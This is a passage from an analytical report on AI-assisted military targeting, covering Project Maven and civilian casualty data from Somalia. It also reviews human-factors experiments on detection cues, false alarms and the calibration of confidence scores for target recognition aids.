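Stanley said the steps he demonstrated had once taken hours and eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. In the war with Iran, the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

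Supporters argue that the system also improves judgment by giving people more time for it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Stanley pointed out that people who stare at video for 16 hours get tired and miss things. He said the project began by wrongly assuming that giving soldiers good models would be enough. At Scarlet Dragon, the team found that it was sending detections to an operations center that ran on whiteboards and PowerPoint slides.

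Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called Maven "exceptionally critical to our function" in an interview quoted by Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no measurement of either.

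In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The argument for using software to increase coverage is persuasive, because without software nobody would look at most of these pictures.

The argument about judgment depends on how commanders use the time they save. Suppose an analyst spends 100 minutes on each target, 97 collecting data and 3 analyzing it, and the platform cuts the collecting to 7 minutes. The analyst could then spend 93 minutes analyzing one target, or get through ten targets in the same 100 minutes with 3 minutes of analysis for each. A tenfold increase in speed looks more like the second choice. Working through more targets need not make any single judgment worse, but at a constant error rate, ten times as many targets would mean ten times as many mistakes.

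### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (The Intercept, November 2026), Shabibi looks for signs of greater precision in casualty records from Somalia. Manson reports that Maven's detection models arrived at Baledogle Airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compares the two years before their arrival with the two years after, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm and has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The strike and casualty figures below come from Bot Mutiny's account of the article, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

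| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The last row compares about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 with 31 or more out of 153, a difference that chance alone could plausibly produce.

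The counts are also uncertain. Airwars draws on news reports, military statements, responses to freedom-of-information requests and Somali social media, according to *Appendix A* (2023), a data appendix hosted by UCLA's law school. The US military's Africa Command had claimed 245 of the 329 likely US strikes in that appendix. Airwars records minimum and maximum estimates because its sources often disagree. In October 2019, Defense One cited research by another monitor, New America, which had counted only two to 18 civilian casualties since 2017. The periods do not match exactly, but 79 deaths is far outside that range.

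The rules for strikes changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Previously, US forces could kill a suspected member of al-Shabaab, the Somali insurgent group, only if they judged the person a threat to the United States. Under the new directive, they could kill anyone they deemed a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The administration also loosened a requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and used private contractors more.

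Shabibi acknowledges these changes and does not claim that Maven caused the increase. He argues that more strikes are consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. Rules that allow more people to be targeted could explain the increase equally well. About eight months of the "before" period fell under the new rules, so the comparison does not separate the two explanations. Monthly figures could show whether strikes rose in the spring of 2017 or only after December. It would help more to compare the figures with those from a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not used.

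Maven's early error rates do not show how often its models were wrong in Somalia. The lowest figures in Manson's book are for new terrain, whereas the first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. His remark suggests looser oversight of the trials there, but it does not establish the models' error rate.

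Shabibi's more modest conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That describes the public record fairly, but the same lack of information would also hide a benefit. To find either a benefit or a harm, a researcher would need to know which strikes began with a Maven detection. Shabibi reports that the number of AI-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified, and for some strikes even classified records may not contain the answer. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when asked whether a strike that had killed a civilian relied on AI, a US military spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing".

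## Bounding boxes and where operators look

In the earlier example of 100 tanks, Maven could add about ten to the number people find alone or reduce it by 24, depending on whether they keep searching outside its boxes. This effect is separate from whether its labels are right. The box is an attention cue that draws the operator's eye to one place and away from others, while the label is a claim about what is there. If a tractor is labelled "tank", the box still marks a real vehicle. The operator will probably look at a box even if it contains only bare ground.

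### The time that a correct cue saves

People search a cluttered scene roughly one object at a time, and on average they find the target after checking half of the other objects. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, write the average search time as

ST = a + nT/2

where n is the number of other objects, T is the time it takes to inspect one and dismiss it, and a is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. A correct cue to the target's location cuts this to a + T. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people looked for objects around a room, and one such cue cut their average time from ten seconds to five. From these results, Warden and colleagues calculate that a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.33 seconds.

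A cue saves more time in more cluttered scenes. At the same values, a scene with 100 other objects would take about 21 seconds to search without a cue and still only five with one. Nearly all of those five seconds are spent confirming the target and responding, which the cue doesn't shorten, so an operator who wants to go even faster has to check less.

### Less scrutiny inside the box, less search outside it

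Warden and colleagues then tested what happens when cues are sometimes wrong. Their 56 participants saw a picture of an object and had to find it among 48 objects in a room. They searched either unaided or with a headset that overlaid one of three cues on their view: an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target that stayed visible. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17 percent of trials for the other.

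The arrow and the map helped more than the picture. But when the cue was wrong, people were more likely to follow the most effective kind without looking carefully at the object. With the picture, people still have to search, but they can compare each candidate with an image instead of a memory. In the group's earlier experiment, where cues were always right, the picture saved only one second, compared with five for the arrow and four for the map, but it improved accuracy by a similar amount.

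A bounding box is more like the arrow than the picture. Putting a reference image of a tank beside the box might give operators some of the picture's advantage, though the experiment did not test an arrow and a picture together. Its participants also knew exactly which object they were looking for. An operator looking for any military vehicle has a harder time confirming one.

The second problem is that operators can miss objects that have no cue. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, some of which were marked by cues that were either 100 or 75 percent reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000), a doctoral dissertation on the same problem, found that cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention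 away from unexpected ones, an effect researchers call attentional tunneling. People noticed more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable, perhaps because the errors kept them looking around. If so, making an aid more accurate could make its operators worse at finding the targets it still misses.

The uncued object may be a person whom the operator must not shoot. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) describe an experiment they had run a year earlier, in which a reliable aid alerted people at a simulated tank gunner's station to enemies. With the aid, the gunners found more enemies but noticed significantly fewer neutral figures, which the aid did not flag.

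### True and false boxes in radar images

The US Air Force tested boxes on radar images long before Maven. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) asked 12 people to find a Scud missile launcher in images from an F-15E's radar. Every image contained the launcher, a similar-looking truck and a communications van. Each person saw the same 180 images twice, once without boxes and once with four boxes placed by an algorithm. They could switch the boxes off and choose an object that had no box.

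Overall, people were right 79 percent of the time with and without the boxes, and took about five and a half seconds either way. But the boxes raised their confidence in their answers from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

Accuracy varied with what the boxes contained. The table gives the percentage of launchers that people located correctly.

| What the four boxes marked | Open ground | Edge of a treeline | Scattered trees | Average |
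|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| No vehicles | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and similar truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

See and colleagues concluded that people did worse with four false boxes than with no help. The figures only partly support this, because the top row averages all 180 images and each of the others covers only 60. The images on which the algorithm failed may also have been hard for people. On open ground, people found every launcher when all four boxes were false, which suggests that those images were easy, not that false boxes helped. A fairer test would compare each set of 60 images with and without boxes. The finding about confidence avoids this problem because it compares the same 180 images with and without boxes.

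### A box, a soft highlight and no aid

If a conspicuous box causes tunneling, a fainter cue might cause less. Soft highlighting marks an object with a blurred glow instead of a hard outline. It had done better than hard highlighting in searches of still images, and US Army researchers wanted to know whether it would work for soldiers watching a moving scene.

Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, analyzed results from 40 soldiers wearing virtual-reality headsets. In each trial, a simulated soldier walked toward the participant, who had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot or let him pass. The researchers blended the friendly and enemy patterns to make the decision harder. Participants also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each participant completed 24 trials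 with a yellow box around the approaching soldier, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no aid. At any time, the aid also wrongly marked three or four of the civilians in view.

Neither the box nor the glow made participants look at the soldier sooner or significantly changed how often they misidentified him. Participants also showed no clear sign of tunneling, reporting the civilian in the window 87.5 percent of the time overall. With the box, they let the soldier come to within 25 meters before deciding, compared with 27.7 meters without an aid, a difference the simulated soldier walked in less than a second.

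The cues had little chance to help in this experiment, because the soldier always came from one of four places and participants typically looked at him within a second of his appearance, which left almost no search time to save. Neither cue showed whether he was friend or enemy. The test for tunneling was also easy, because the civilian appeared in about 80 percent of trials, always in one of four windows, and moved slightly. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that the false marks may have made participants rely less on the aid. The null result is therefore weak evidence that boxes are harmless.

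The study does not support soft highlighting, however. Participants found the glow more frustrating than having no aid, and several reported eye discomfort, possibly because its grainy rendering made it flicker. With the glow, they noticed the civilian 81 percent of the time when he appeared while they were looking at the soldier, and 90 percent when he appeared on a timer. The lower rate when they were looking at the soldier is a tentative sign of the problem that soft highlighting was supposed to reduce.

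*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) used a faster task and varied the distance more carefully. The simulated soldier started 50 or 75 meters away and always appeared inside a box. In two of the three blocks of trials, a readout above the box showed an estimate of how likely he was to be an enemy. The 29 soldiers in the analysis misidentified 30 percent of the simulated soldiers who started at 50 meters and 40 percent of those who started at 75. The readout made little difference to the overall error rate, but it seems to have changed which errors the participants made.

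The change appeared with soldiers who wore the clearest camouflage but started far away. When participants had only the box, 18 percent of their "enemy" decisions were wrong, compared with 39 percent when the readout was a bar and 33 percent when it was a row of dots. No such increase appeared for soldiers who started nearby. Gardony and colleagues infer that participants trusted the readout more when the target was hard to see. If so, participants relied on the readout most when it was least accurate, because its accuracy improved as the soldier approached. But the estimates are imprecise, with ranges of 6 to 34 percent for the box alone and 20 to 47 percent for the dots.

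### False-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids

Two aids can be equally reliable overall but make opposite errors. In Chen and Terrence (2008), 24 students acted as gunners in a simulated tank while supervising a ground robot and answering radio questions. An aid showed the direction of enemies through a vibrating belt and a dot on a diagram. Each run had ten enemies and ten civilians, and the aid never cued the civilians.

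Half of the students had an aid that announced all ten enemies but gave eight false alarms. The other half had one that gave no false alarms but announced only two of the ten enemies. The researchers counted both as 60 percent reliable. Across the three versions of the robot task, students with the aid that gave false alarms found an average of 66 percent of the enemies and 36 percent of the civilians. Those with the aid that missed enemies found an average of 55 percent of the enemies and 49 percent of the civilians.

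With 12 students in each group, those gaps could easily be due to chance. The clearer result was that students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention found more enemies with the miss-prone aid, while the rest found more with the false-alarm-prone one. Those who rated their attention control as good apparently ignored some correct alerts after too many false ones, while the others relied too much on the miss-prone aid when it gave no alert. Chen and Terrence report a similar pattern for civilians, but their statistic, F(1, 16) = 3.602, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, not below 0.05 as they state.

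A larger experiment found false alarms clearly worse than misses. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes, with no time limit. A detection aid marked the objects it detected with a floating tank icon. For one group, the aid's errors were misses (tanks without icons), and for the other they were false alarms (houses with icons). The aid's reliability varied from 25 to 100 percent.

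The miss-prone aid never made people miss more tanks than they did alone, even at its least reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid correctly marked every tank, but it made people miss more than they did alone even when its share of errors was fairly small. People using it were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those using the miss-prone aid, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Both mistakes were more common with distant objects.

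Search times may explain this. People searched longer as the aid missed more tanks, but less as it marked more houses, and Monfort and colleagues suspect that in the second case they gave up. Participants gave the two kinds of aid similar trust ratings.

Part of the gap may come from the number of tanks in the scenes rather than from the false icons, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Each level of reliability had 36 objects that were either tanks or falsely marked houses. For the miss-prone group, all 36 were tanks at every level. For the other group, at 25 percent reliability, nine were tanks and 27 were houses. The participants also had one task and plenty of time, unlike Chen and Terrence's gunners, and tanks without icons stood in plain view. Monfort and colleagues accept that misses might do more harm in a harder search.

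Setting one minimum reliability for every aid is therefore unwise. Chen and Terrence cite a review in which Wickens and Dixon estimated that automation is worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. But Monfort and colleagues cite an experiment in which an aid that missed up to 70 percent of targets still helped. An evaluator needs separate figures for misses and false alarms, and for near and distant objects.

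### Where to set the display threshold

The same detection model can be prone to misses or to false alarms, depending on the score at which the software starts to draw boxes. Suppose an aid processes 1,000 images, 100 of which contain one vehicle each. For simplicity, assume that false boxes appear only in empty images, at most one per image. The figures below are invented but show the usual pattern.

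| Threshold | Vehicles boxed | False boxes | Share of boxes that are false | Share of unboxed images that contain a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 450 | 83% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 | 56% | 2.4% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 17% | 5.3% |

At a threshold of 0.8, an operator who looks only at boxes can find at most 50 vehicles. An operator who also searches the unboxed images and spots half of the vehicles there can find 75. At 0.3, the aid boxes 95 vehicles, but an operator tired by false boxes might skip a fifth of those vehicles and find only 76. The best threshold depends on how operators respond to it, which the detector's accuracy figures don't measure.

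See and colleagues review older radar experiments that tried to find how many false cues people can tolerate. In one, operators designated the correct target 67 percent of the time without cues. With cues, they reached 93 percent when no cues were false and 90 percent with one false cue per image, but did no better than 67 percent with three. In another, cues significantly improved performance when there was one false cue per image, but not when there were four or eight. Participants in that experiment also found too few false cues disconcerting. See and colleagues' own algorithm proposed as many as 51 regions in a single image, so they showed only the four that scored highest.

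That rule limits clutter on the screen, but it also acts as a threshold that changes from image to image. A strong candidate in a crowded vehicle park may not get a box, even though a weaker one in an empty field does. A fixed threshold avoids this but lets the number of boxes vary widely.

Some aids under development in 2018 were meant to let soldiers adjust the threshold. Monfort and colleagues advise limiting this, because soldiers who fear missing a threat will want to lower the threshold and may not notice that the extra false alarms are making them miss more threats. Adjustment can still be useful, since an analyst making a first pass over a large area can tolerate more false boxes than a soldier looking through a sight. Operators need to know the threshold whoever sets it, because they cannot infer it from the boxes.

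### What an empty screen means

The last column of the table shows how often an image without a box contains a vehicle. At a threshold of 0.3, about one unboxed image in 90 does. At 0.8, about one in 19 does, but an unboxed image looks the same to the operator at either threshold. In unfamiliar terrain, the model might find only ten of the 100 vehicles, which is close to the worst accuracy that Manson reports for Maven's first models. With 100 false boxes, 90 of the 890 unboxed images would then contain a vehicle, or 10.1 percent. That is almost the same as the rate across all the images, so the operator would learn almost nothing from the lack of a box.

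A screen may also be empty because cloud covered the ground, the feed dropped out before the model could process it, or the vehicle was of a type not on the model's list. An operator who concludes in these cases that nothing is there has even less support for that categorical judgment than the Vincennes crew had for "F-14". This is also default acceptance, since the ground counts as empty unless someone decides to search it. One remedy would be to shade the areas the aid has not processed and state how many vehicles it is likely to miss in similar terrain.

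Computer-aided detection software in radiology similarly marks possible tumors on medical scans. Gardony and colleagues (2022) summarize research in which conspicuous marks drew attention away from other important information or led people to stop searching too early, especially when what they were looking for was rare. Vehicles are rare in most surveillance imagery, so marks may well affect operators of target recognition aids in the same way.

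But the comparison has limits. Unlike radiologists, drone operators face camouflage and decoys, and they watch moving video rather than a still image they can return to. Later scans and biopsies also reveal many of the cancers that radiologists miss, so a hospital can estimate how often its marks mislead them, while a military unit may never learn that its operators missed a vehicle.

More direct evidence may come from a project funded by the US Office of Naval Research on how the number and placement of augmented-reality cues affect search time and errors. NUI Lab's *AR visual search and cognitive load* describes recent sessions and a paper in preparation, but gives no results.

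## What a confidence score means

An operator who reads "launcher 0.92" beside a box could reasonably take it to mean that 92 of 100 such detections are launchers. That is true only if somebody has tested and adjusted the detector on images like those on the screen, with about the same mix of vehicles.

### Where the number comes from

In the earlier example, the softmax turned raw numbers of 2.0 for "tank", 1.6 for "truck" and 0.1 for "background" into scores of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08. Detectors that score each class separately use the sigmoid function instead,

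σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

which turns 2.0 into 0.88 and 1.6 into 0.83. Sigmoid scores need not add up to 1. Some detectors then multiply the class score by an estimate of how well the box fits the object. If that estimate is 0.7, the 0.88 for "tank" becomes 0.62. The same raw numbers can therefore appear on the screen as 0.55, 0.88 or 0.62, depending on the formula. (In practice a network trained with a different formula would also produce different raw numbers, but comparing scores from two companies' models is no easier for that.)

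Softmax scores look like probabilities, but neither the formula nor training guarantees that they match how often the detector is right. Training commonly uses a penalty of −log p, where p is the network's score for the correct class. The penalty is 0.105 for a score of 0.9 and only 0.010 for a score of 0.99. The network can keep reducing the penalty by raising its scores on training images that it already labels correctly, and those higher scores carry over to new images on which it is less accurate. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, a 2025 paper, describes a simple case in which a network for telling vehicles from animals gave scores that were too close to 0 and 1.

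### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set the terms for most later work. (They are not the Guo and colleagues who measured reliance.) They call a model perfectly calibrated if

Pr(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the score. Nobody can check this for every possible score, so researchers sort the predictions into M bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps and weights each bin by its size:

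ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and conf is their average score. Suppose an aid makes 100 predictions. Sixty have an average score of 0.9, and 48 of those (80 percent) are right. The other 40 have an average score of 0.6, and 26 of those (65 percent) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

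On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 percent, while a five-layer network of a 1998 design had 4.9 percent. The deeper network was more accurate but overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, cut the deeper network's ECE to 1.3 percent. The method divides all the raw numbers by one constant T before the softmax, with T chosen to fit labelled images that the network did not train on. With T = 2, the scores in the tank example become 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. The label is still "tank", because dividing by a constant does not change which number is largest. But if the display threshold stays at 0.5, the display no longer draws the box.

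A score can have a low ECE and still not help the operator. If an aid is right on 80 of 100 detections and shows 0.8 beside every one, its ECE is zero, but the operator can't use the score to tell the right detections from the wrong ones. Averaging can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose half of the detections scored 0.8 are in the open, where 90 percent are right, and half are under trees, where 70 percent are right. Together they average 80 percent, so that bin adds nothing to the ECE. A low ECE can also result from the choice of test images. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) reports an ECE of about 0.06 for a drone detector, but notes that nearly all its test frames contained a drone, so any model that was confident and right most of the time would look well calibrated.

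### Why detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers

An image classifier gives every image a label and a score, but a detector gives no score to the objects it misses. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore compares scores with precision, the share of detections that are correct. If 100 detections are scored 0.9, 90 of them should be correct. A detector could meet this standard and still miss half of the vehicles. It also gives no score for the claim that a piece of ground is empty, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out, so there is nothing to calibrate when the screen is blank.

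Whether a detection counts as right also depends on how closely its box fits the object. *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, by Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, shows a street scene in which the boxes around two cars overlap the true outlines by 0.74 and 0.48, measured as intersection over union. If the required overlap is 0.5, the second detection is an error, even though there is a car in the box. If it is 0.4, both detections are right. The same confidence scores could therefore be well calibrated under one rule and badly calibrated under the other.

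Some researchers want the score to reflect how well the box fits the object as well. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) requires the score to match precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. Under this definition, a calibrated 0.72 could mean that 90 percent of the detections are right and their boxes overlap the objects by 0.8, or that 72 percent are right and their boxes are perfect. A self-driving car has to steer around whatever is in the box, so a combined number may suit it. An operator deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher needs the two numbers separately, because they can see a loose box on the image but not a one-in-four chance that the label is wrong.

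Measured calibration also depends heavily on which detections the test includes. Oksuz and colleagues added meaningless one-pixel boxes with a score of zero to a detector's output. Zero is the correct score for a wrong box, so the detector's measured calibration improved. Kuzucu and colleagues found that the detector with the worst calibration at a confidence threshold of 0.3, a common choice in research, had the best calibration at 0.7. Anyone testing an aid should therefore count only the detections that operators would see.

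With a suitable test, recalibration works well on familiar images. Kuzucu and colleagues tried it on 14 detectors using isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones. Average calibration error fell from 11–34 percent to 7–9 percent, with almost no effect on detection accuracy. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also reports large improvements from the method. The most accurate of the 14 detectors had the smallest calibration error before any correction, so the 2017 finding that better networks have worse calibration does not fully apply to detectors.

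### Changed weather, terrain and sensors

All these corrections assume that the images encountered in use resemble the images used to derive the corrections. Dataset shift occurs when they do not. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) surveys its causes, which include a different sensor, fog, a new background, objects at a different scale, and classes that have become more or less common.

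Kuzucu and colleagues tested a detector that had a calibration error of 12.8 percent on everyday photographs. Recalibrating it with other images from the same collection reduced the error to 1.3 percent, but recalibrating it with images from a different collection raised the error from 12.8 to 14.2 percent. A team that tunes an aid's scores on desert footage and then sends it to a forest may also make the calibration worse without noticing.

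Bad weather can affect the scores and the detections separately. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a driving detector's expected calibration error (ECE) was already high in clear conditions, at 0.44, and rose to 0.58 at night. In a test by Kuzucu and colleagues with simulated fog, recalibrated scores on the remaining boxes were nearly as reliable as in clear weather, with an error of 10.0 percent compared with 9.0. But the detections became considerably worse, and a combined measure of misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes rose from 56.8 to 69.5 percent. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that thresholds chosen on the original images do not guarantee any particular miss rate when conditions change.

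Researchers often test radar recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of carefully made radar images of military vehicles. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) describes results on it as near-perfect. A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, so harder versions of the test, as in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), train the model on images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 30 or 45 degrees.

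A detector may still draw a box correctly around a camouflaged vehicle but give it the wrong label. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tested detectors on photographs of tanks, howitzers and other vehicles under foliage, netting and special paint or covers. The vehicles were generally still easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart. The photographs were taken close up from the ground, though, and camouflage probably hides more from a drone.

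The usual remedy is to recalibrate with labelled images from the new conditions, but a unit at war is unlikely to have these for a new area. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explores ways to recalibrate without labels by estimating the model's accuracy on the new images.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar objects

A low score may mean the picture is ambiguous. At long range, a tank and a truck can produce nearly the same few pixels, and even a detector trained on thousands of both can't reliably tell them apart. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned. A model that has never trained on combine harvesters has no good basis for labeling one, even in a sharp picture that is unambiguous to a person.

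The softmax function converts a model's raw numbers for each class into scores that depend only on the differences between those numbers. Raw numbers of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.1 therefore produce the same scores as −8.0, −8.4 and −9.9. If the second set came from an object that matched none of the classes well, the display would not show the poor match. An unfamiliar object, such as a harvester, can also get a high score if it looks more like a tank than like anything else on the list. For example, raw numbers of 1.0 for "tank" and −3.0 for both "truck" and "background" give "tank" a score of 0.96.

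*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) separately estimated detectors' aleatoric uncertainty (from ambiguous images) and epistemic uncertainty (from the limits of what the model has learned), and found almost no correlation between them (r = 0.048). Epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and largest versions of one model, while aleatoric uncertainty depended mostly on the images. The distinction matters to an operator because the two kinds have different remedies. Moving the drone closer may resolve an ambiguous image, but it would not help if the model was never trained to recognize a harvester. Given a sharper view, the aid might label the harvester "tank" with a higher score.

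### Proposals for a separate measure of competence

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab proposed one answer in a 2022 poster on Smart Sensor, a Pentagon project to build an AI "brain" for surveillance drones. After sessions with drone crews and intelligence analysts, the designers introduced a "competency measure", which starts from ordinary confidence and accounts for what the machine has trained on. The poster gives no formula or test results. If the measure merges the two into one number, it will have the same weakness as a score that merges label and box, because an operator who sees a low value won't know whether to get a better picture or stop relying on the aid.

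Oksuz and colleagues built and tested a separate measure for accepting or rejecting a whole image. They take the three detections with the highest scores, subtract each score from 1, and average the results. A high average means that even the top detections scored low. For one detector, this measure ranked an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They attribute the result to training, which includes vast amounts of background and so discourages high scores for unfamiliar objects. The result is evidence against the fear that detectors give high scores to everything.

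But the result depended on how strange the images were. The figure was 99.8 percent for pictures of house numbers and 84 percent for everyday photographs of objects outside the training classes. For a detector trained on street scenes, it was 95 percent on the everyday photographs. A civilian truck that resembles a launcher is closer to the everyday photographs, which were the harder case. In surveillance, the method would probably also reject an ordinary empty field, because Oksuz and colleagues set their cut-off using images with the known objects blanked out. An image with three familiar tanks and one unfamiliar vehicle would pass. The measure could help flag a failed sensor or an unsuitable region, but an operator also needs warnings on individual boxes.

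*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists such warnings, in place of forced labels, among the goals for future radar systems.

### The same detector in two regions

A score can become wrong when the mix of vehicles changes, even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in testing. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of missile launchers and 2 percent of other vehicles. (The 90 percent is a hit rate, which is often called sensitivity but is not the d′ defined earlier.) The detector examines 10,000 vehicles in each of two regions.

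| | Launchers are 1% of vehicles | Launchers are 20% of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 100 | 2,000 |
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 198 | 160 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 92% |

The detector is equally good in both regions. In the first, though, there are so many other vehicles that 2 percent of them outnumber the launchers. If s is the share of launchers flagged, f the share of other vehicles flagged and π the proportion of launchers, the chance that an alert is right is

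sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)].

An engineer who calibrated the detector in the second region could justifiably display 0.92 for an average alert. If the unit then moved to the first region, the software would still display 0.92, but about seven in ten alerts would be wrong.

In principle, this error is simple to correct by converting the score into odds, multiplying by the new odds of meeting a launcher, and dividing by the old ones. The old alert has odds of 1,800 to 160, or 11.25. The odds of meeting a launcher drop from 1:4 to 1:99, so the corrected odds are 11.25 × 4/99 = 0.45, which is the 31 percent in the table. The same correction reduces an individual score of 0.99 to 0.80.

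Somebody has to supply the proportion of launchers, which may be what the unit is trying to find out. If the true figure is between 0.5 and 2 percent, the chance that an alert is right is between 18 and 48 percent. The correction also assumes that the other vehicles look as they did before. If the enemy puts out decoys, or local farmers use a truck that resembles a launcher, and the detector flags 4 percent of other vehicles instead of 2, the chance that an alert is right falls from 31 percent to 19.

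### What the display would have to state

An uncalibrated score is still useful for ranking detections if higher scores tend to go with better ones. An analyst with 1,000 boxes to review and time for only 50 can start with the highest scores. But an operator who sees "0.92" beside a single box may mistake it for a 92% probability that the detection is correct.

To support that reading, the interface would have to show whether the number is the probability that there is a vehicle, that the vehicle is a launcher, or that the label is right and the box fits. It would also have to show the sensor, terrain and weather for which someone had checked the scores, and the assumed proportion of launchers. The number of checked cases also matters. If 45 of 50 test detections were right, the true rate could plausibly be from 79 to 96 percent, so two decimal places would be misleading.

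Most of this detail can be one click away. The label beside the detection box could be as short as "launcher: about 30 in 100 such alerts are right", with a separate mark if the tests did not cover the object or the conditions. Where nobody has tested the aid in similar conditions, "not tested here" would be more accurate than any percentage. Experiments on displayed confidence address whether operators make better decisions with such wording.

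Without this information, a confidence score can mislead operators in the same way as the categorical label. An operator who reads "0.92" cannot see that it is based on tests in a region with twenty times as many launchers as the operator's own. A platform that records which model produced each detection, as Palantir's storage format allows, could look up that model's test record and show it.

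## What operators do with displayed confidence

Showing a confidence score should help operators accept the right detections and check the doubtful ones if four conditions hold. The score has to track how often the label is right, and operators have to notice it and read it correctly. They also have to do better than the aid when its score is low, or checking gains nothing. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, so at least one of these conditions must often fail.

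Some early research looked at the reliability of an aid as a whole. A soldier's combat identification aid, mounted on a rifle, sends a query to the transponders that friendly soldiers wear on their helmets. If no reply comes back, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated aid, varied its reliability, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those people adjusted their response bias to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the people who had to work it out themselves. But one figure for the whole aid can't help an operator decide which "unknown" to doubt, because that takes a separate score for each case.

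### When the scores are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in all three groups, but the researchers gave each group a different average confidence score.

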